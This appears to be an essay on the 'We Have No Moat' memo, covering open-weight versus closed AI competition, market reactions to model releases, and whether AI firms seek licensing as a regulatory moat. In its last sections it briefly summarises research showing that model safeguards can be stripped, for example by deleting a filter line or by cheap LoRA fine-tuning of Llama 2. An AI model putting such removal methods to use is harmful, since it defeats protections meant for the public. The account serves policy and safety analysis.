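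Many customers also don't need the newest model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, but adds that either kind is good enough for tasks under eight hours. Mozilla has long campaigned for open software, so it isn't neutral, but the reasoning is sound. Once an open-weight model can do a company's fixed set of routine tasks, the lag no longer matters to that company.

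Nicolas accepts that each model becomes a commodity but denies that the companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI release a new leading model about every eight weeks, roughly half the time open developers need to catch up, so they can always charge for something better than the free alternative. As evidence, he cites prices on OpenRouter, where closed models cost 4.3 times as much as open ones in January and 6.2 times as much in October.

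The widening premium is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares average prices across whatever models people happened to use. If developers send more of their routine work to the cheapest open-weight models, the open average falls and the premium grows, even if nobody pays more for a closed model. Still, developers who could switch in minutes are paying six times as much for nearly a third of their tokens, so closed models must offer them something that open-weight models don't.

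By Buffett's definition, a three-month lead is not a moat, even if a company keeps renewing it. The moat would have to be whatever lets a few companies do so while others can't. Within months of the leak, Vipra and Korinek (2023) replied to the memo directly in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, arguing from economies of scale. Training a leading model costs a great deal, but answering one more question costs very little. If training costs $100 million, a company that answers ten million questions has to recover $10 from each, while one that answers a billion has to recover 10 cents. The biggest seller can therefore undercut everybody else, leaving little room for newcomers. Vipra and Korinek expected a tendency towards monopoly among the most capable models and intense competition among less capable ones.

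"We Have No Moat" was right about the competition among models behind the frontier. No company has a monopoly at the frontier, but only a few have held the lead. Open weights complicate the argument that scale protects these companies, because any host can sell an open-weight model without having to recover the cost of training, which the developer has already paid. Scale protects the leaders only as long as the developers who give their models away can't afford to match them.

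Vipra and Korinek also thought that Sernau had been right about secrecy. Trade secrets might matter less than control of the products around a model, and Taboga develops this point with evidence from the stock market. He compared share prices around the releases of R1 and Kimi K3. The broad American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies suffered:

| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
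|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Zhipu AI | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |

R1 was extremely cheap, and investors seem to have concluded that the world would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. But Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion over the following year. Kimi K3 cost about half as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used so many tokens that running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less. It was also half as fast. Its arrival most hurt Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that also make open-weight models and have little else to sell. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which make open-weight models but also have other large businesses, hardly moved.

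Taboga concludes that companies are safer if they have assets that published weights don't provide, such as a large user base, software that customers have built into their work, and enough chips to serve everyone. He does not claim that the releases caused the price changes. Both releases came during earnings season, and in July 2026 chip shares were already falling and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. The pattern fits his explanation, but two episodes are too few to establish it.

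Moonshot ran into one of these limits within days of launching Kimi K3, when it had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Its recurring revenue in June 2026 was about $300 million a year, an amount Anthropic was earning every two or three days. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-run gap as more a question of economics than of ability, since revenue pays for the next training run. Moonshot has other sources of money, at least for now. In July it was reportedly preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion.

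## Does the memo show that AI companies want regulation as a moat?

The memo doesn't show that AI companies want regulation as a moat. Sernau wrote about Google's technology and never discussed lobbying. One can reasonably argue that some AI companies have sought rules that would hurt their competitors more than themselves, but the evidence comes from other sources, and several people who made that argument didn't use the memo.

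### From the memo to the Senate hearing

Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), recommended licensing or registration for AI models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", with tests before release and publication of the test results. Senator Jon Ossoff asked him where to set this threshold. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Altman answered that the computing power used for a model would be the easiest measure, but that he would prefer to use capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. When Senator Peter Welch compared this to licensing a nuclear reactor, Altman called it a great analogy.

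The objection came up at the same hearing. When Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman himself mentioned a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". Gary Marcus, a professor and AI entrepreneur testifying beside him, called the problem regulatory capture. He feared rules so heavy that only the big players could comply.

The memo entered the debate a week later, when Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* quoted Sernau at length and concluded that Altman was asking Congress to protect OpenAI from open-source upstarts. On 20 June Gruber (2023), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, went further. He wrote that since reading the memo, it had seemed clear to him that Altman believed it too and was therefore working on "a regulatory moat to protect OpenAI". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson also mentioned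 the leak, in a note to *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*. She attributed the "no moat" claim to Google, although it was one engineer's opinion.

Others made the same case without relying on Sernau's memo. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group, was already using the phrase "regulatory moat" in the week of the hearing, in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*. Clem Delangue, who runs the open-model distributor Hugging Face, tweeted that requiring a licence to train models would concentrate power in the hands of a few. The tweet, as Techdirt quotes it, doesn't mention the memo.

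The venture capitalist Bill Gurley discussed the same issue in a talk that September (Mollman, 2023, *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*). Gurley had once invested in a company that wanted to help cities offer free wireless internet. He said Verizon and Comcast sent lobbyists to the Pennsylvania legislature to stop it. He thought AI companies were now disparaging open source "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". Mollman points out that venture capitalists also stand to gain if the startups they fund can challenge the leaders.

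### What the argument assumes

The version that includes the memo has four steps:

1. AI companies have no technical moat.
2. They therefore have a motive to look for another kind.
3. Regulation would cost their rivals more than it costs them.
4. So when they ask for regulation, they are asking for a moat.

Sernau argues only the first step, that AI companies have no moat, though the leading companies have kept a lead of a few months. The argument that they want regulation as a moat doesn't depend on his claim, because a company with an excellent product would also welcome higher costs for its rivals.

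Gruber's version has another problem because it depends on what Altman believed. Altman told the senators that the open-source community was doing amazing things but that only "a relatively small number of providers" would be able to build the most advanced models. That is nearly the opposite of Sernau's forecast. Altman may have been more worried in private, but Gruber gives no evidence of it.

An interview from March 2023, before Sernau posted his memo, is better evidence of a commercial motive. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that releasing powerful models openly was "a bad idea" and would one day be dangerous, but that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". However, he was explaining why OpenAI kept its own models closed, which is different from asking the government to restrict other people's.

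### Raising rivals' costs

The economics behind the third step comes from *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), which compares two ways a company can harm a competitor. It can cut its prices until the competitor gives up, but it loses money in the meantime and may never earn it back. Or it can raise the competitor's costs. This pays off immediately, even if the competitor stays in business, because rivals with higher costs produce less, and the company can then raise its price or take some of their customers.

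Salop and Scheffman modelled a dominant firm surrounded by many small ones. A measure that raises everybody's costs is still profitable for the dominant firm if it pushes up the market price by more than it pushes up the firm's own average cost. In symbols, the condition is

ΔMC / ΔAC > 1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εs)

Here ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' cost of producing one more unit, and ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost. The dominant firm's market share is σ. The elasticities ε and εs measure how strongly customers' demand and the small firms' output respond to price.

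Suppose the dominant firm has 60% of the market, ε is 1 and εs is 2. The right-hand side is then 1 + 1 / (0.4 × 2) = 2.25, so the measure has to hit the small firms at least 2.25 times as hard as the dominant firm. With a market share of 90%, the figure rises to 6, because the few remaining rivals have little influence on the price. The strategy is therefore most attractive when a company has many rivals who can expand quickly, which is how Sernau described the open-source community. His premise strengthens the motive, although the motive doesn't depend on it.

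Compliance costs often work differently, because much of the bill is the same whatever a company's size. If a licence costs $2 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $10 billion and 40% for one with $5 million. The formula above doesn't capture a fixed bill, because the bill doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs. A fixed bill does harm by driving small firms out or discouraging new ones from starting. Americans for Prosperity add that a startup might deliberately stay small to avoid the rules.

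Regulation can also require things that an open-weight developer can't do, however much it spends. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that once the public can download a model's weights, nobody can recall all the copies. The developer can't see what people do with those copies or make anyone install a fix. One example of such regulation is California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, says that the most advanced open-weight models could not have met the bill's requirements for monitoring and other duties after release.

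OpenAI was already doing this kind of monitoring. Altman told the Senate that offering models through its own services let the company watch for misuse and act on it. A legal duty to monitor would therefore have cost OpenAI little extra, but it would have ruled out open release altogether. Salop and Scheffman had described the general case, a compulsory product standard that excludes rivals and costs the dominant firm almost nothing. Such a duty is a more serious worry than the $2 million bill, since even a rich company like Meta couldn't get around it by spending money.

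### Do exemptions solve the problem?

Altman asked Congress to spare small companies, researchers and open-source projects, though he said at the hearing that "we still need them to comply with things" because a smaller model can also do great harm. OpenAI repeated the request in a statement that Bryson quotes, proposing that projects below "a significant capability threshold" should not need licences or audits.

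Bryson thought the exemption itself was self-serving. In her view, OpenAI wanted to escape ordinary checks on its products and staff, while anyone who came close to its capabilities would face a heavy burden. OpenAI would bear that burden too, but as the leader it would lose less. Her account of who would benefit is plausible, but it would apply to almost any rule that is stricter for more dangerous models.

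A threshold's effect depends on what it measures. New York's RAISE Act applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. For a company of that size, the hypothetical $2 million cost would be 0.4% of revenue, which is hardly a barrier. Moonshot had annual recurring revenue of about $300 million in June 2026, so it would have been below the threshold even though its models are among the best available for download.

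A threshold based on capability or computing power does less for open developers, because it exempts weak models rather than small companies. In 2023 it would probably have exempted Alpaca and Vicuna. Today it could well cover Kimi K3, regardless of Moonshot's revenue. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls this a "regulatory cliff". Developers work freely on open models until the models cross the threshold, as some already have in the European Union, and then may face liability they have no clear way to limit. The article advocates for open models, but this part of its reasoning is hard to fault, because an exemption for models far behind the leaders doesn't help anyone who wants to compete with them.

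### What the companies did when rules were on the table

If AI companies wanted regulation as a moat, they ought to have welcomed it when governments offered some. Often they did the opposite.

Gruber's own post begins by quoting a report in *Time* by Billy Perrigo, who had obtained documents from the European Commission. Perrigo reported that while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation, OpenAI was lobbying to weaken significant parts of the EU's AI Act in ways that would reduce the burden on the company. Gruber took this to mean that Altman wanted OpenAI, and nobody else, to be exempt. The quoted passage doesn't show this, and a company that likes regulation in general but dislikes the particular rules that apply to it would likely lobby the same way.

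In May 2025, Altman testified before Congress for the first time since his 2023 hearing. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" and that he hardly mentioned safety. The timing fits poorly with the moat theory. DeepSeek had released R1 less than four months earlier, so open-weight models threatened OpenAI far more than in 2023, and a company seeking legal protection from them had more reason than ever to ask for it.

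But the politics had also changed. The new administration had revoked President Biden's order on AI risks, so a request for licences would probably have failed. *Altman's Moat*, an essay from February 2026, reports that Altman was again calling for strict rules, this time with a global body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He had also warned that unregulated open-source models could help people make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks.

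Critics can explain a company's support for regulation as building a moat and its opposition as protecting its profits, so neither is much of a test of their theory. The company's positions on individual provisions would be more informative. A company that wants a moat should support provisions that are harder for its rivals to meet and resist those that everybody can meet at a similar cost.

AI Frontiers provides some evidence of such a pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for licensing and for export controls on the most advanced models, both of which are less burdensome for companies that keep their weights private. Large technology companies objected when the Biden administration required them to report safety test results, and they have resisted similar requirements in the EU. Open-weight developers can test a model before release just as well as closed developers can.

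This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The companies in the two examples may not be the same, and Altman's 2023 proposal only partly fits the pattern, since it included both a licence and tests with published results. Companies that keep their models closed may also sincerely think open release is dangerous, in which case they would support the same provisions.

### Can rules hold back a model that anyone can copy?

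The memo partly conflicts with the argument that critics built on it. Sernau called control over the use of AI a fiction. If he was right, a licensing law would make a poor moat, since hobbyists would carry on regardless. The law would work as a moat only if capable models came from a few large developers whom a government could find. Techdirt cited the memo as proof that small competitors were winning, then worried that Congress could shut them out.

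The two claims are easier to reconcile if "open source" includes businesses as well as hobbyists. A law can protect OpenAI's income without reaching every laptop, as long as it reaches the companies that host open-weight models and the companies that pay to use them. AI Frontiers reports that members of Congress have repeatedly proposed to allow the open release of advanced models only if they pose a low risk, and that such proposals would make it a crime to upload, or even download, models that don't qualify. Banks, hospitals and American hosting companies would obey, even if the model came from a Chinese developer outside Congress's jurisdiction. Kimi K3 is also too big for a laptop, so most people who want to use it need a host.

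This gives the critics a stronger argument than the one they took from Sernau. A ban on open weights might protect the leading companies' revenue better than it protects the public, because law-abiding customers would go back to closed models while a criminal would need only one illegal copy. But a ban that stopped large developers from publishing dangerous models in the first place would keep those models from criminals too, as long as nobody leaked the weights and developers abroad also didn't publish theirs.

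### A motive doesn't settle whether a rule is justified

Even if Altman wanted a moat, licensing might still be a good idea. Drug companies benefit when regulators keep small competitors out of the market, but that has no bearing on whether drugs need testing. Marcus saw no contradiction in warning the senators about regulatory capture and, minutes later, supporting checks both before and after a model's release. The essay *Altman's Moat* agrees with Altman that stricter rules are necessary and doubts only that he should shape them.

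Researchers who worry about open release have drawn on some of the same facts as Sernau. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue that some future models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Anyone who has the weights can disable the safeguards. Users could remove the safety filter from the image model Stable Diffusion by deleting a single line of code. Users can also fine-tune a model for harmful purposes, and nobody can undo the release.

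Seger and colleagues cite the memo to argue that open release can strengthen a leading developer, which is why Sernau recommended it to Google. They don't cite it for his confident claim that nobody could control open models. Their argument complicates the critics' account, because a large company can also entrench its position by publishing weights.

Later experiments provide evidence that safeguards are easy to remove, and some of these experiments used LoRA, the technique Sernau favoured. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes a team that used LoRA to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Another team removed the protections from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service for customers, but a developer can withdraw such a service.

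Seger and colleagues acknowledge that a company may cite safety when it really wants an edge over its competitors. They still want governments to oversee the release of the most capable models, because a mistake could not be undone. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accepts that people can strip out safeguards cheaply but argues that restricting access may make AI less safe. It argues for several layers of protection instead, such as safety tests and gradual release. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restrictions, but advised the government to prepare to act as models improved.

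Some safety duties would not exclude open models. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data produces safeguards that are harder to remove by later fine-tuning. An open-weight developer can filter its data and run safety tests before release. A law that required such measures would be much less useful as a moat than one that required monitoring or recall.

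Companies on both sides of the debate also hold opinions that match their commercial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and favour keeping the most advanced ones closed. Nvidia, which favours open weights, sells the chips that people need to run them, and Hugging Face distributes the models. Dismissing Altman's case for licensing because of self-interest would therefore mean dismissing Delangue's case against it too.
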